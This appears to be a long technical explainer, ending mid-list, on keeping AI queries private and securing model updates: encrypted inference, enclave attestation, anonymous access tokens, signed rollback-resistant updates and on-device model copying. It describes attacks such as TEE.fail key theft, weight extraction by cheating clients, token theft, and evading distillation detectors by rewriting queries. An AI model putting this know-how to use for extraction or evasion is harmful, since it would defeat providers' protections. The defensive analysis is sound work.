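Many recent systems use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one ciphertext and gives slightly inexact results. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, used it to run an open model with 8 billion parameters:

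1. The client converts its prompt into embeddings, encrypts them and sends them with special keys that let the server calculate but not decrypt.
2. The server multiplies the encrypted embeddings by the model's weights, which it holds in readable form.
3. CKKS can only add and multiply, so the server replaces functions such as softmax with polynomials that give nearly the same values.
4. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity for further calculation. The server restores it from time to time with an expensive operation called bootstrapping.
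5. The server returns the encrypted result, and the client decrypts it.

With a 128-token prompt, one pass through the model took 366 seconds on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 1,652 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. Each pass produces one new token, so a 100-token answer would take about ten hours at that rate, although reusing earlier results could shorten this.

Published averages can hide long waits. *MOAI* (2026) reports an average of 2.36 minutes per 128-token input for BERT, a much smaller model that analyses text instead of writing it, but the inputs are processed in a batch of 256 that takes about ten hours. Memory is another obstacle, because the server has to hold large ciphertexts and keys. Storing the weights in a form ready for CKKS saves time but takes still more memory. In *AEGIS* (2026), it cut one step of BERT from 354 to 270 seconds.

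### Secure multi-party computation

In secure multi-party computation, several parties calculate a result together without showing one another their inputs. They usually split each number into random-looking shares. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 100 and the client's secret is 7. The client sends 42 to one server and 65 to another, run by a different company. The shares add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100, but neither server can learn anything about the secret from its own share. If both servers know that a model weight is 3, they multiply their shares by it and return 26 and 95. The client adds these and gets 21, which is 3 times the secret.

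Multiplying two secret numbers takes some preparation. Suppose the parties already hold shares of two random numbers, a = 5 and b = 9, and of their product, c = 45, though nobody knows the numbers themselves. To multiply x = 7 by w = 3, they reveal only the differences x − a = 2 and w − b = −6. Then

xw = c + (x − a)b + (w − b)a + (x − a)(w − b) = 45 + 18 − 30 − 12 = 21

and each party can compute its share of this sum from its shares of a, b and c. The differences reveal nothing about x or w because a and b are random. Non-linear functions need several rounds of messages, which makes the method slow on connections with long delays.

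Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 private inference systems and estimated what four of them would cost with a larger model:

| System | Time per token, 7–13 billion parameters | Estimate for 70 billion | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA (two parties) | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | Leaves out preparation, which would produce 1.4 terabytes of keys per query at 70 billion |
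| PUMA (three parties) | 2.7 minutes | 27 minutes | Needs a very fast network and parties that don't collude |
| BumbleBee (two parties, with homomorphic encryption) | 14 minutes | 2.3 hours | Runs on ordinary processors |
| NEXUS (homomorphic encryption only) | 28 minutes | 4 hours | Averages 52 seconds at the smaller size in batches of 32 |

An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds per token. Das and colleagues found only one directly comparable pair of systems among 1,891 possible pairs, so the table isn't a ranking. Even figures for the same system vary. Zhou and colleagues give about five minutes per token for PUMA, while the table's figure of 2.7 minutes excludes the time to process the prompt.

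Researchers keep making these systems faster. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a 25.7% shorter online time than SIGMA on a large version of BERT. But private inference would need to be thousands of times faster to compete with ordinary inference. Since 2024, the largest model that anyone has run under full cryptographic protection has had 13 billion parameters. Faster chips alone won't close the gap, because the three interactive systems in the table would exchange 18 to 58 gigabytes per token at 70 billion parameters, which would take 24 to 77 minutes over a 100-megabit connection.

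Another way to save time is to let the client do the difficult non-linear steps on unencrypted numbers. *CipherGenome* (2026) uses this approach for a model of DNA sequences and processes 1,024 tokens in 6.85 seconds on two H100s. But it transfers about 9 megabytes per token, so the same job would take at least 12 minutes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The client also sees intermediate results as well as the final answer, which could help it solve for the weights, as attackers did with logistic regression.

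### Confidential computing and attestation

Confidential computing is much faster because the processor works on ordinary numbers. It keeps them in a protected area called an enclave, or trusted execution environment, and encrypts them before they leave the chip for main memory. Before sending a query, the client checks the enclave by a process called attestation:

1. The client sends a random number, so that the server can't reply with an old attestation.
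2. The hardware computes a hash of the software in the enclave. It signs this hash, the random number and the enclave's public key, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with those of software it accepts.
4. The client encrypts its query with the enclave's public key.
5. The enclave decrypts the query, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

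Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the best-known service of this kind, handles tasks that the model on an iPhone or Mac can't. Apple promises to use each request only to answer it, and to delete it afterward. Encryption can't enforce this promise, because a server that has decrypted a request could keep a copy. Apple therefore publishes the software images that its servers run, and the user's device checks a server's attestation before sending it a request.

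In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) point out that Apple has released only part of the source code, and that outsiders can't rebuild the software to confirm that it matches the released code. Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to establish what that program does.

Cloud companies sell businesses similar protection. In May 2025, Google announced confidential servers with H100 chips for AI training and inference, according to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk.

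### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD server processors. The attacker places a small device between a memory module and its slot and records the encrypted data passing between them. The processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can use these repetitions to work out secret keys. The equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. The attacker must also take control of the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

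The most valuable keys sign attestations. The researchers extracted some from fully updated machines and, as The Hacker News (2025) reports, used them to compromise Nvidia's confidential computing too. An operator with such a key could run a customer's AI workload with no protection and still pass the customer's checks.

WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks from the preceding weeks, worked only on an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD published advisories about TEE.fail but repeated their response to the earlier attacks, that their products aren't designed to resist physical access.

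Confidential computing still helps against remote attackers, who can't insert a device into a server. The replies are less reassuring to a customer who distrusts the operator, because the operator has physical access and controls the operating system. A small company that rents out GPUs may also guard its machines less closely than a large cloud provider does. PCC runs on Apple's own hardware, which TEE.fail did not target. Its servers have tamper switches, and it sends requests to randomly chosen servers, which makes it harder to target one person.

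### The client can still extract the model

The client still decrypts the answer, as with ordinary encryption, so none of the three methods prevents extraction. Even the formal guarantee of secure multi-party computation does not cover what the output reveals, according to *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025).

For now, the cryptographic methods hinder distillation mainly by being slow. At 366 seconds per token, one H100 would need more than a century to produce 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. Confidential computing runs models at close to normal speed, so it doesn't hinder distillation in this way.

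Some secure inference protocols make extraction easier than an ordinary interface does. These protocols assume that the client and server are "semi-honest", meaning that each follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. In *Muse* (2021), Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues examined what happens when the client doesn't follow the protocol. Suppose a value inside the network is 5, split into shares of 12 for the server and −7 for the client. If the client changes its share to −6, the calculation continues with 6 instead of 5. If the output then rises by 3, the client has learned that the weight between that value and the output is 3.

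A cheating client can change values deep inside the network and work out the weights one layer at a time. This attack needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack through an ordinary interface, where a client can change only the input, whose effects pass through every layer and are hard to disentangle.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues also designed a protocol that prevents this kind of cheating. It attaches a check value to each share, and a client that alters the share can't produce a matching one. After a preparation phase, it took about twice as long as a similar protocol without the checks. The protocol with checks removes only the extra advantage the client gained from cheating.

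Many designers still assume that clients follow the protocol. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four allow for malicious ones. Yet *SEEK* (2022) describes another extraction attack on protocols that combine homomorphic encryption with multi-party computation. Fan and colleagues treat the weights as public and don't try to protect them. A provider with a secret model should therefore check which attackers a protocol was designed for before adopting it.

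### Hiding who is asking

A provider that can't read a question may still know who sent it from the network address or the account. Oblivious HTTP hides the address by sending each request through a relay that another company runs:

1. The client encrypts the request for the provider and sends it to the relay.
2. The relay sees the client's address but can't read the request. It passes the request on.
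3. The provider decrypts the request but sees only the relay's address.
4. The answer returns by the same route.

This works as long as the relay and the provider don't compare records. The provider still needs to know that the sender is entitled to use the service, but a normal account would reveal the sender's identity. Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards, uses anonymous access tokens instead. AI Engineer (2025) compares such a token to an arcade coin, which shows that someone has paid but not who.

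The issuer uses a blind signature to sign each access token without seeing it. Suppose the issuer's public key is (33, 3), its private key is 7, and the client wants a signature on the number 13.

1. The client picks a secret number, 2, and computes 13 × 2³ mod 33 = 5. It sends 5 to the issuer.
2. The issuer signs it by computing 5⁷ mod 33 = 14.
3. The client divides by its secret number and gets 7.
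4. Anyone can check the signature, because 7³ mod 33 = 13.

The issuer has seen 5 and 14. When the client later presents 13 and 7, the issuer can confirm the signature but can't tell which signing request it came from.

Apple uses blind signatures twice, so an access token for PCC has this life:

1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that it is eligible. It gets a long-lived token, which is valid for several days.
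2. Through the relay, the device shows the long-lived token to a second service and gets a batch of one-time tokens. It keeps about 50 in stock, and they expire after roughly 12 hours.
3. For each request, the device encrypts the question and the long-lived token for a PCC server and attaches a one-time token that the gateway can read.
4. The gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request on.
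5. The PCC server decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token and answers.

Apple enforces its rate limit in the second step, by refusing to issue more one-time tokens. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Private to Tell*, estimate the limit at several million tokens of text per user per day. If the limit is 3 million and each question and answer together use 1,200 tokens, one device could collect 10,000 answers in four days. Apple's apps offer only set tasks such as summarising, so an extractor would also need software that can send custom prompts. Dittmar and colleagues built such software for a Mac with some security features turned off.

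The checks were also looser than Apple's documentation suggested. Dittmar and colleagues could use a "one-time" token two to five times, so a batch of 50 would cover 100 to 250 requests. The PCC server also accepted long-lived tokens whose signatures the researchers had replaced with zeros, although a request still needed a valid one-time token.

Anonymity makes the theft of access tokens harder to deal with. In an attack called Serpent, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues copied the tokens from one Mac to another that had used up its allowance. The second Mac worked again immediately, and its usage counted against the first Mac's allowance. A thief would need to install malicious software on the victim's Mac, and the victim would probably have to approve a prompt. After that, the victim couldn't cancel the stolen tokens, and Apple couldn't trace the thief. Apple moved the long-lived token to better-protected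 storage in macOS 26.2, but Zhou, Zhao and colleagues say attackers might still get round this, and they recommend cryptographically binding access tokens to their rightful user.

### Limits for anonymous clients

One-time tokens are inconvenient for rate limiting because the provider has to issue one for every request. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) would replace a batch of them with one credential that works a fixed number of times. Yun (2026), in *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*, describes the protocol, which works roughly like this:

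1. The provider issues a credential that contains a secret known only to the client.
2. The provider announces a limit for a given context, such as 100 requests today.
3. For each request, the client chooses an unused number below the limit. It combines this number with its secret and the context to produce a tag, and proves that it followed the rules.
4. The provider checks the proof and rejects any tag it has seen before.

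Reusing a number on the same day produces the same tag, so the client gets at most 100 requests a day. Tags from different numbers look unrelated, so the provider can't tell whether 100 requests came from one client or from 100.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, stopped work on ARC in July 2026. According to the history published with Hernandez, Yun and Wood's draft, its working group had not found an attractive version that would prevent quantum computers from linking requests. Someone could record ARC requests now and link them years later with a quantum computer. The older blind signatures don't have this problem, as Patton (2026) explains in *Late binding with PQ privacy*. A quantum computer could forge new blind-signature access tokens but couldn't link old ones to the people who received them.

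Another proposal, Schlesinger and Katz's *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026), suits language models better because model answers vary in cost. Each access token holds a hidden balance. To spend 12 of its 100 credits, a client hands in its token and gets a new one worth 88, and the provider can't link that payment to the client's next one. The provider can also cut off a client without knowing who it is, by refusing to return a new token. A client with one token can make only one request at a time.

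Cloudflare and Google are exploring this design for limiting AI agents, according to Schlesinger in *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration*. The work is at an early stage, and the February 2026 version (Schlesinger and Meunier, 2026) is an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted.

All these schemes limit the use of each credential, so an attacker can get around the limit by collecting more credentials, as distillers did with accounts. A provider can check identities or payment before it issues a credential, but it can't later compare holders' behavior to discover that 500 credentials belong to the same campaign.

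### Looking for extraction in queries nobody can read

Hiding queries and hiding clients interfere with different kinds of monitoring. If a hospital sends encrypted queries from a named account, the provider can still count them and compare the account's payment method and timing with those of other accounts, but it can't run detectors that compare the text of queries. Those detectors work if the queries are readable and the clients are anonymous. However, an alarm about a window of 1,500 queries then doesn't identify the accounts to block. PCC hides both the query and the client, so Apple has little to rely on besides the rate limit.

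If a provider runs a detector on homomorphically encrypted queries, the detector's verdict is also encrypted with the client's key, so only the suspected attacker can read it. Multi-party computation could reveal a yes-or-no verdict to the provider, but it would further slow down inference that is already very slow.

Confidential computing is the most practical option because the enclave can read the question. The provider could include a detector in the attested software and let it report only a credential's suspicion score. The service that issues access tokens would then stop issuing them to credentials with high scores. Apple's design allows for something similar. Each encrypted request includes the long-lived token so that Apple can act on abuse later, but Apple hasn't yet introduced measures that do this.

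A detector of this kind would have to store a client's earlier requests, since a single extraction query looks ordinary. Apple promises that PCC does not retain them. The enclave could store only a running score, but it would still need to know which requests came from the same device. Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC's one-time tokens contain a value that lets anyone who also has the long-lived token link requests in this way, and they classified this as a vulnerability. Apple could use such links to recognise a distiller, but also to build a record of an honest user's requests.

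The detector's verdict can leak information too. A provider could write a detector that flags every question about abortion or a rival company, and attestation would still confirm that this program was running. Users therefore need independent experts to inspect the detector. But if its code and settings are public, an attacker can run a copy and rewrite questions until they pass. Keeping some of the settings secret makes this harder, but then outsiders can't fully check what the detector reports.

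Private inference also makes false alarms harder to correct. When an ordinary service flags an established customer, an employee can read the conversation before deciding on a ban. In a private service, an employee can do this only if the customer reveals the questions, which a hospital that sent patients' notes may not be allowed to do. The provider could temporarily cap the customer's usage instead of banning them, but someone distilling the model could then continue at a slower pace.

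## Signing and encrypting over-the-air model updates

Unlike an inference interface, an update channel sends out the model's weights, so an attacker who can read them in transit doesn't need extraction queries. An attacker may also try to make a device install something other than the developer's latest version, and an older version often suffices. For example, if a developer retrained a model because it repeated customers' phone numbers, an attacker who reinstalled the old weights would restore the leak.

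### From build to activation

Suppose a phone maker releases version 8 of an assistant with 2 billion parameters, which takes up 4 gigabytes. A careful update works like this:

1. The build server hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the table that converts text into tokens. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest, a format that Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes for model files.
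2. The developer signs the manifest, which is only a few kilobytes long. The signature still protects the weights, because changing one of them changes the file's hash.
3. The server encrypts the weights and publishes everything on a distribution network.
4. The phone downloads the manifest and checks its signature, its version number and whether the model suits this phone.
5. The phone then downloads the 4 gigabytes and checks their hash.
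6. It decrypts the weights into a spare storage slot while the old model keeps running from another.
7. It checks the hash of the decrypted weights, switches to the new model and runs a few test questions.
8. If the answers are acceptable, the phone confirms the update and reports success. If not, it switches back.

The spare slot doubles the storage to 8 gigabytes. Sending only the weights that changed saves bandwidth, and *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) estimates the saving at 95% to 98% for minor updates that change 2% to 5% of the weights. This estimate seems to leave out the data needed to identify which weights changed. With two bytes for each new value and four for its position, the saving would be 85% to 94%, although a more compact encoding could recover some of the difference.

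Partial updates need extra checks. The changes from version 7 to version 8 produce unusable weights when a phone applies them to version 6, so the manifest has to specify the starting version. The proposed method also skips changes smaller than about 0.0001, which leaves the phone with slightly different weights from the build server's. The developer therefore has to apply the partial update first and sign the hash of the resulting weights, or valid updates will fail the final check.

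A signature check at installation doesn't detect later changes to a model file. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) identified eleven Apple model files marked as updatable, for tasks such as predicting which widgets a person will use. Apple's framework allows a program on the device to retrain such models for the device's owner. The paper argues that, without signature checks, a personalised file looks the same as one an attacker has altered. A developer could avoid this by keeping personal changes in a separate file and checking the signed original each time the model loads.

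### What a valid signature misses

A signature stays valid after the file is out of date, so an attacker can save version 6 and send it again a year later, which is called a rollback attack. In a freeze attack, the attacker blocks the new version, so the phone doesn't detect an update. An attacker can also combine genuine files from different releases, such as version 8's weights with version 6's content filter. An attacker who steals the signing key can sign any file.

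Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, tested nine attacks on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Their updates were "knowledge packs", collections of documents that a local model consults, but the checks would be similar for weights. Signature and hash checks rejected a pack from an unknown signer, one with an altered passage and one with a search index from a different build. They accepted the other six:

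- an older pack
- a reissue of the current pack
- an expired pack
- a pack made for a different embedding model
- a pack signed with a revoked key
- a pack signed with the revoked key but labelled with the current one

A second verifier also checked version numbers, expiry dates, compatibility and revoked keys. It rejected all nine, and the median time rose only from 4.53 to 4.55 milliseconds. The extra checks are easy to get wrong, however. The researchers' first version accepted the mislabelled pack because it tried the signature against every trusted key and then checked whether the key named on the label had been revoked. They also assumed that an attacker couldn't reset the version number stored on the device.

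### The Update Framework

The best-known answer to these attacks is The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that grew out of research on flaws in Linux package managers. It divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs | Main purpose | Where the keys belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that devices should trust for every role | Replacing stolen keys | Offline |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the files | Detecting altered or substituted files | Offline |
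| Snapshot | Version numbers of all current targets lists | Preventing mixtures of old and new | Offline |
| Timestamp | Version and hash of the current snapshot, with an expiry date | Revealing that someone is withholding updates | Online |

The snapshot matters when several teams publish files separately. One team might sign the list for the weights and another the list for the content filter. The snapshot records which versions of the two lists belong together.

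Suppose a phone that uses TUF has recorded timestamp 120, snapshot 45 and targets list 12, which describes model version 8. An attacker who controls the phone's Wi-Fi connection attempts a rollback with files saved from the time of model version 6: timestamp 98, snapshot 37 and targets list 10. All three files have genuine signatures.

| What the attacker sends | Keys the attacker has stolen | Why the phone refuses |
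|---|---|---|
| The saved files | None | Timestamp 98 is lower than 120 |
| A new timestamp 121, pointing to snapshot 37 | Timestamp | Snapshot 37 is lower than 45 |
| Timestamp 121 promising snapshot 46, with the saved snapshot | Timestamp | The snapshot's own number is 37, not 46 |
| Timestamp 121 and a new snapshot 46, pointing to targets list 10 | Timestamp and snapshot | Targets list 10 is lower than 12 |
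| The same, but promising a targets list 13 | Timestamp and snapshot | The attacker can't sign list 13 |

To install the old model, the attacker also needs the targets keys, which the developer keeps offline.

If the attacker instead keeps sending timestamp 120, the phone doesn't learn of any newer update. TUF can't force an update through a blocked connection, but it can make the blockage detectable. If each timestamp expires after a day, a phone that still has timestamp 120 two days later should report a possible freeze. In the published steps, however, the client stops without an error when the version number is unchanged, before checking the expiry date. The client should therefore also check the expiry date on its stored copy. The device needs a reliable clock too, since an attacker who can set it back can make an old timestamp look current.

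Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures "heartbeats" and describes them as by far the most controversial part of TUF, because they address a narrow threat. They also create work, because every device reports a problem at once if the developer's timestamp server is down for longer than the expiry period.

TUF protects against stolen keys with threshold signatures, which require several keys to sign the same file. Suppose each of five keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and a valid file needs three signatures. If the thefts are independent, the chance that three or more keys are stolen that year is about 1 in 100,000. Thefts aren't independent if the keys are in the same safe, so the developer should give them to different people in different places.

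In The Update Framework (TUF), the developer replaces a stolen key by publishing a new root file. Enough of the old root keys and enough of the new ones must sign it, so a phone that has been off for a year can check each root file against the one before it until it reaches the latest. If thieves get enough root keys to sign a root file themselves, TUF can't repair the damage over the update channel.

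An attacker can also use version numbers to block updates, which is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. Someone with the timestamp key could sign timestamp metadata with version number 2,000,000, and devices would then reject genuine updates with lower numbers as rollbacks. When the root role replaces the timestamp or snapshot key, devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot records, so they can accept lower version numbers again.

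A bug in the software can defeat a correct design. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-23992* (January 2026) described a flaw in go-tuf, an implementation of TUF. A compromised or badly configured server could set the number of required signatures to zero, which turned off verification. Version 2.3.1 fixed the flaw.

TUF also assumes a single trusted repository, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out. If a company's devices look for "assistant-v8" both on an internal server and on a public model hub, an attacker could publish a different file under that name on the hub. TUF can verify each source separately, but the company's software has to choose which source to use.

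The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure projects, lists The Update Framework (TUF) as "graduated", its highest maturity level. TUF has had that status since December 2019.

### Going back on purpose

Rollback protection can stop operators from restoring an earlier model when a new one is faulty. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes a system for confidential cloud applications that allows authorised rollbacks and records each one and its justification in a tamper-evident log.

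With TUF, the developer can return phones to an older model by signing a new targets list with a higher version number. If model version 8 gives bad answers and the current targets list is number 12, the developer signs list 13 with version 7's files in it. The phone accepts list 13 because its number is higher than that of the list it already has. An attacker can't sign such a list without the targets keys.

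A phone that can't start its new model has to fall back to the previous version without waiting for the developer. An attacker with physical access could exploit this by corrupting version 8 to force the phone back to version 7. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) requires the device to keep a protected record of the latest version it has seen and to refuse anything older.

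If applied strictly, that rule leaves a phone with no working model if version 8 fails. A compromise is to store a minimum version separately and raise it only for security fixes. An ordinary version 8 would leave the minimum at 7, so the phone could still go back to version 7. If version 9 fixed a leak of training data, the phone would raise the minimum to 9 after confirming that the new model worked.

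### Vehicles and small devices

Uptane adapts TUF for vehicles. A car contains dozens of small computers from different suppliers, and some are too weak to carry out all of TUF's checks. The Uptane standard lists four goals an attacker might have: reading updates, blocking them, making a component malfunction, or taking control of the vehicle.

Uptane uses two repositories. The image repository holds every approved file, signed with offline keys. The director repository keeps an inventory of each car and uses online keys to sign a list of the files that car should install. A computer in the car that performs the full checks installs a file only if both repositories list it with the same hash, so someone who takes over the director can make that computer install only approved files. A weaker computer checks only the director's list and relies on the car's main update computer for the other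 checks.

This suits AI models that depend on other parts of the car. For example, a model that detects drowsy drivers may work only with a particular camera, and the director can match the model to the camera. The director can also send a file encrypted for one computer.

The industry body IEEE-ISTO published the first Uptane standard in July 2019, according to The Update Framework's project history. Uptane moved to the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation a month later, and the standard has since reached version 2.1.0. Vehicle researchers have also worked on alternatives, including UniSUF. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) examines how to guarantee that UniSUF never installs obsolete software and that every update eventually ends, even after an error.

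Sensors and cameras often have little memory and run on batteries. The IETF is developing a compact manifest format for them called SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things). *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines the manifest as a short program of simple commands, such as "compare the device model", "copy this file" and "check its hash". The device checks compatibility before it does anything else, so a camera doesn't waste its battery downloading a model for a different chip.

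SUIT also saves resources by letting a device delete the installation instructions after installing an update. The signature remains valid because the manifest contains the instructions' hash. The device can also replace the developer's signature with a check that uses its own secret key and takes less computation, provided it can protect that key. Each manifest has a sequence number, and the device must choose the latest valid manifest. If that manifest fails, the device may try the next latest, depending on the application's policy. The minimum version described above would be part of such a policy.

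A companion draft, *Encrypted Payloads in SUIT Manifests* (Tschofenig, Housley and colleagues, 2025), lists machine learning models, software, firmware and personalisation data among the things a developer might encrypt.

Neither document was a finished standard in early September 2026. IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* listed both in the publication queue, held up by a missing reference. Records from the RFC Editor, which publishes the standards, show an earlier version of the manifest held up by a third draft, on update management. On 18 June, the IETF listed that draft as still needing approval. The technical design is therefore close to final, but a manufacturer that adopts it now should allow for small changes.

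### Signing model files

Many companies download models from public hubs to put on devices, and they need to know that the files come from the stated developer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a common format for signatures that let them check this. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) developed the format with industry partners. According to HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, it works with models of any format and size and accepts several kinds of keys.

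One option is Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online identity instead of a long-lived key. The developer logs in, receives a certificate that lasts only minutes, signs the manifest, and records the signature in a public log. There is no permanent key to steal, and developers can search the log for signatures they didn't make. Anyone else can also see in the log that a signing took place, which a company may want to keep private for an unreleased model.

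A user verifying a model has to specify whose signature to expect. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* introduces a tool in which the user supplies both the claimed identity and the login provider that confirms it. Without this step, an attacker could sign a malicious model under their own name and it would pass verification.

Model hubs have been the first to adopt signing. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. This does not cover models from other publishers. OpenSSF says it has integrated the format into NGC and Google's Kaggle, but describes the Kaggle work partly as an experiment in making signing easier. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) sets out maturity levels for adoption and discusses future standards. A signature protects users only if their software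 checks it and refuses unsigned files.

These signatures do not by themselves prevent rollback. The signature on version 6 of a model stays valid after version 8 comes out, so a developer who distributes signed models still needs TUF or something similar.

A signature does not show how a model behaves. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added 150 false passages to a knowledge pack, signed it with the proper key and installed it. Both of their verifiers accepted it. On 30 questions the model had previously answered correctly, it now gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and got one wrong in another way. A reviewer might have spotted the false passages by reading them, but nobody can check 2 billion weights that way, so a developer has to test a model's behaviour before signing it.

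### One key for each device

TUF doesn't keep an update's contents secret, so the developer has to encrypt the weights separately. Encrypting the 4-gigabyte file individually for a million phones would produce 4 petabytes of data. Developers usually encrypt the file once with a random key, then encrypt that key separately for each phone. At 40 bytes each, a million encrypted keys take 40 megabytes, and every phone can download the same encrypted file.

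The SUIT encryption draft offers two ways to protect the key that encrypts the update file. In the first, AES Key Wrap, the developer and the device already share a secret. This is simple, but anyone who steals the developer's list of secrets can decrypt every device's updates. If a manufacturer puts the same secret in all its cameras to save effort, a thief who extracts it from one camera can decrypt the updates for all of them.

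The second method uses a key pair for each device, and the developer stores only the public keys. For each update, the developer creates a temporary key pair, and the developer and device derive a shared secret as in TLS. The device uses this secret to decrypt the file's key. Unlike the temporary keys in TLS, the device's key pair stays the same across updates, so someone who extracts its private key can also decrypt earlier updates they recorded.

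A future quantum computer could do the same without touching the device. *Threat Modeling for Enhancing Security of IoT Audio Classification Devices* (2025) therefore uses quantum-resistant encryption alongside conventional encryption when sending models. A model's commercial value fades within a few years, but medical records it has memorised may stay sensitive for decades.

Key release goes further by withholding the file's key until the device has proved what software it is running:

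1. At registration, the phone's secure hardware creates a key pair and never releases the private key.
2. The phone downloads the encrypted model.
3. It asks the developer's key server for the file's key and sends fresh attestation, the signed hardware evidence that confidential computing also uses.
4. The server checks that the phone is registered, that nobody has reported it stolen, and that its software is unmodified and up to date.
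5. The server encrypts the file's key for the phone's secure hardware and sends it.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes this kind of link between hardware and licence to keep paid models off unauthorised devices. Key release also helps prevent rollback, because the server can withhold keys for versions with known leaks. But a phone that still holds an old key can decrypt that version without contacting the server, and TEE.fail showed that attackers can sometimes steal the keys that sign attestations. The method also excludes devices that never go online, unless someone delivers their keys another way. Once a phone has decrypted the weights, its owner may be able to copy them.

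### Limits on downloads, enrolment and keys

An inference interface limits queries because an attacker needs thousands of answers to copy the model. But a decrypted update file contains the whole model, so the owner of a single genuine phone can obtain it without exceeding any limit on key requests. Rate limits on an update channel mainly prevent overload and make large-scale abuse visible.

Downloads use more server capacity than any other step in an update. Sending 4 gigabytes to a million phones over a total capacity of 100 gigabits a second takes 3.7 days, even if no phone downloads the file twice. Limiting each phone to a few downloads per version stops a faulty or malicious client from wasting that capacity. Limits per network address work less well. If a hospital has 400 devices behind one address and the server allows each address ten downloads an hour, the last device waits 40 hours.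 Devices also need to limit how much they download. In TUF, a device stops downloading when it reaches the size given in the signed metadata, so an attacker can't fill its storage with endless data.

The server should limit how many devices each factory can enrol, because fake devices could otherwise collect keys, just as fraudulent accounts collect answers. A factory that makes 10,000 phones a day has no reason to register 200,000 in a day. The server should also require evidence that the hardware is genuine, since one fake device that enrols is enough to get the model.

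A legitimate phone needs to request only one key per model version, apart from a few retries. More requests than that from the same phone suggest a fault or a copied identity, and requests for many old versions suggest that someone is collecting them. Refusing the extra requests may also block the real owner, so the server should offer another way to prove ownership.

A single rate limit on the whole service can delay a security fix. Suppose version 8 leaks training data and the developer releases version 9 to stop it. If the key server handles only five requests a second, a million phones need more than 55 hours to get their keys. If those phones retry every minute, they make this worse by sending almost 17,000 requests a second. Phones should wait a random and increasing time between attempts, and the developer should reserve capacity for urgent fixes. Limits for each phone can stay in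 place, because an urgent update requires only one key per phone.

Checks for new versions also need separate capacity. The timestamp file is tiny, but if it shares a rate limit with model downloads, some phones won't get a new one before the old one expires. Those phones will then report a freeze attack, although the delay came from the developer's own server.

If a 20-megabyte adapter or filter can temporarily stop the leak, it can reach a million phones over the same network in under half an hour. For planned releases, phones can download the encrypted file days in advance and request only the key on release day.

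Developers often send an update to a small group first in case it is faulty. The IETF's draft on update management would give developers, distributors and device operators finer control over distribution and installation. In a fleet of one million phones, an ordinary release might go to 10,000 for several days before going to the rest, while an urgent fix might be tested on the same 10,000 for only an hour.

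## What on-device models and successive updates reveal

Once a device has decrypted an update, its owner can look for the weights in memory. An owner who finds them doesn't need to extract the model through queries. The owner can also query the model as fast as the device can run it, with no account or rate limit. At 10 milliseconds a query, even an attack that needs 64 million queries would take about a week.

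### Copying models out of apps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a machine learning model on the phone. The study measured each model file's entropy, its randomness in bits per byte, to tell which models the developers had encrypted. Encrypted files score close to the maximum of 8, while ordinary model files typically score between 3.5 and 7.5. By this test, 602 of the apps (41%) contained models that anyone could copy from the installation file, and on Google Play the share was 74%.

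The researchers then tried to recover encrypted models with a deliberately simple method:

1. They ran the app on their own phone with Frida, a tool that inserts code into a running program.
2. The inserted code waited for the app to release a large block of memory.
3. Just before the release, it copied the block, because by then the app had decrypted and loaded the whole model.
4. The researchers checked whether the copy had the structure of a known model format.

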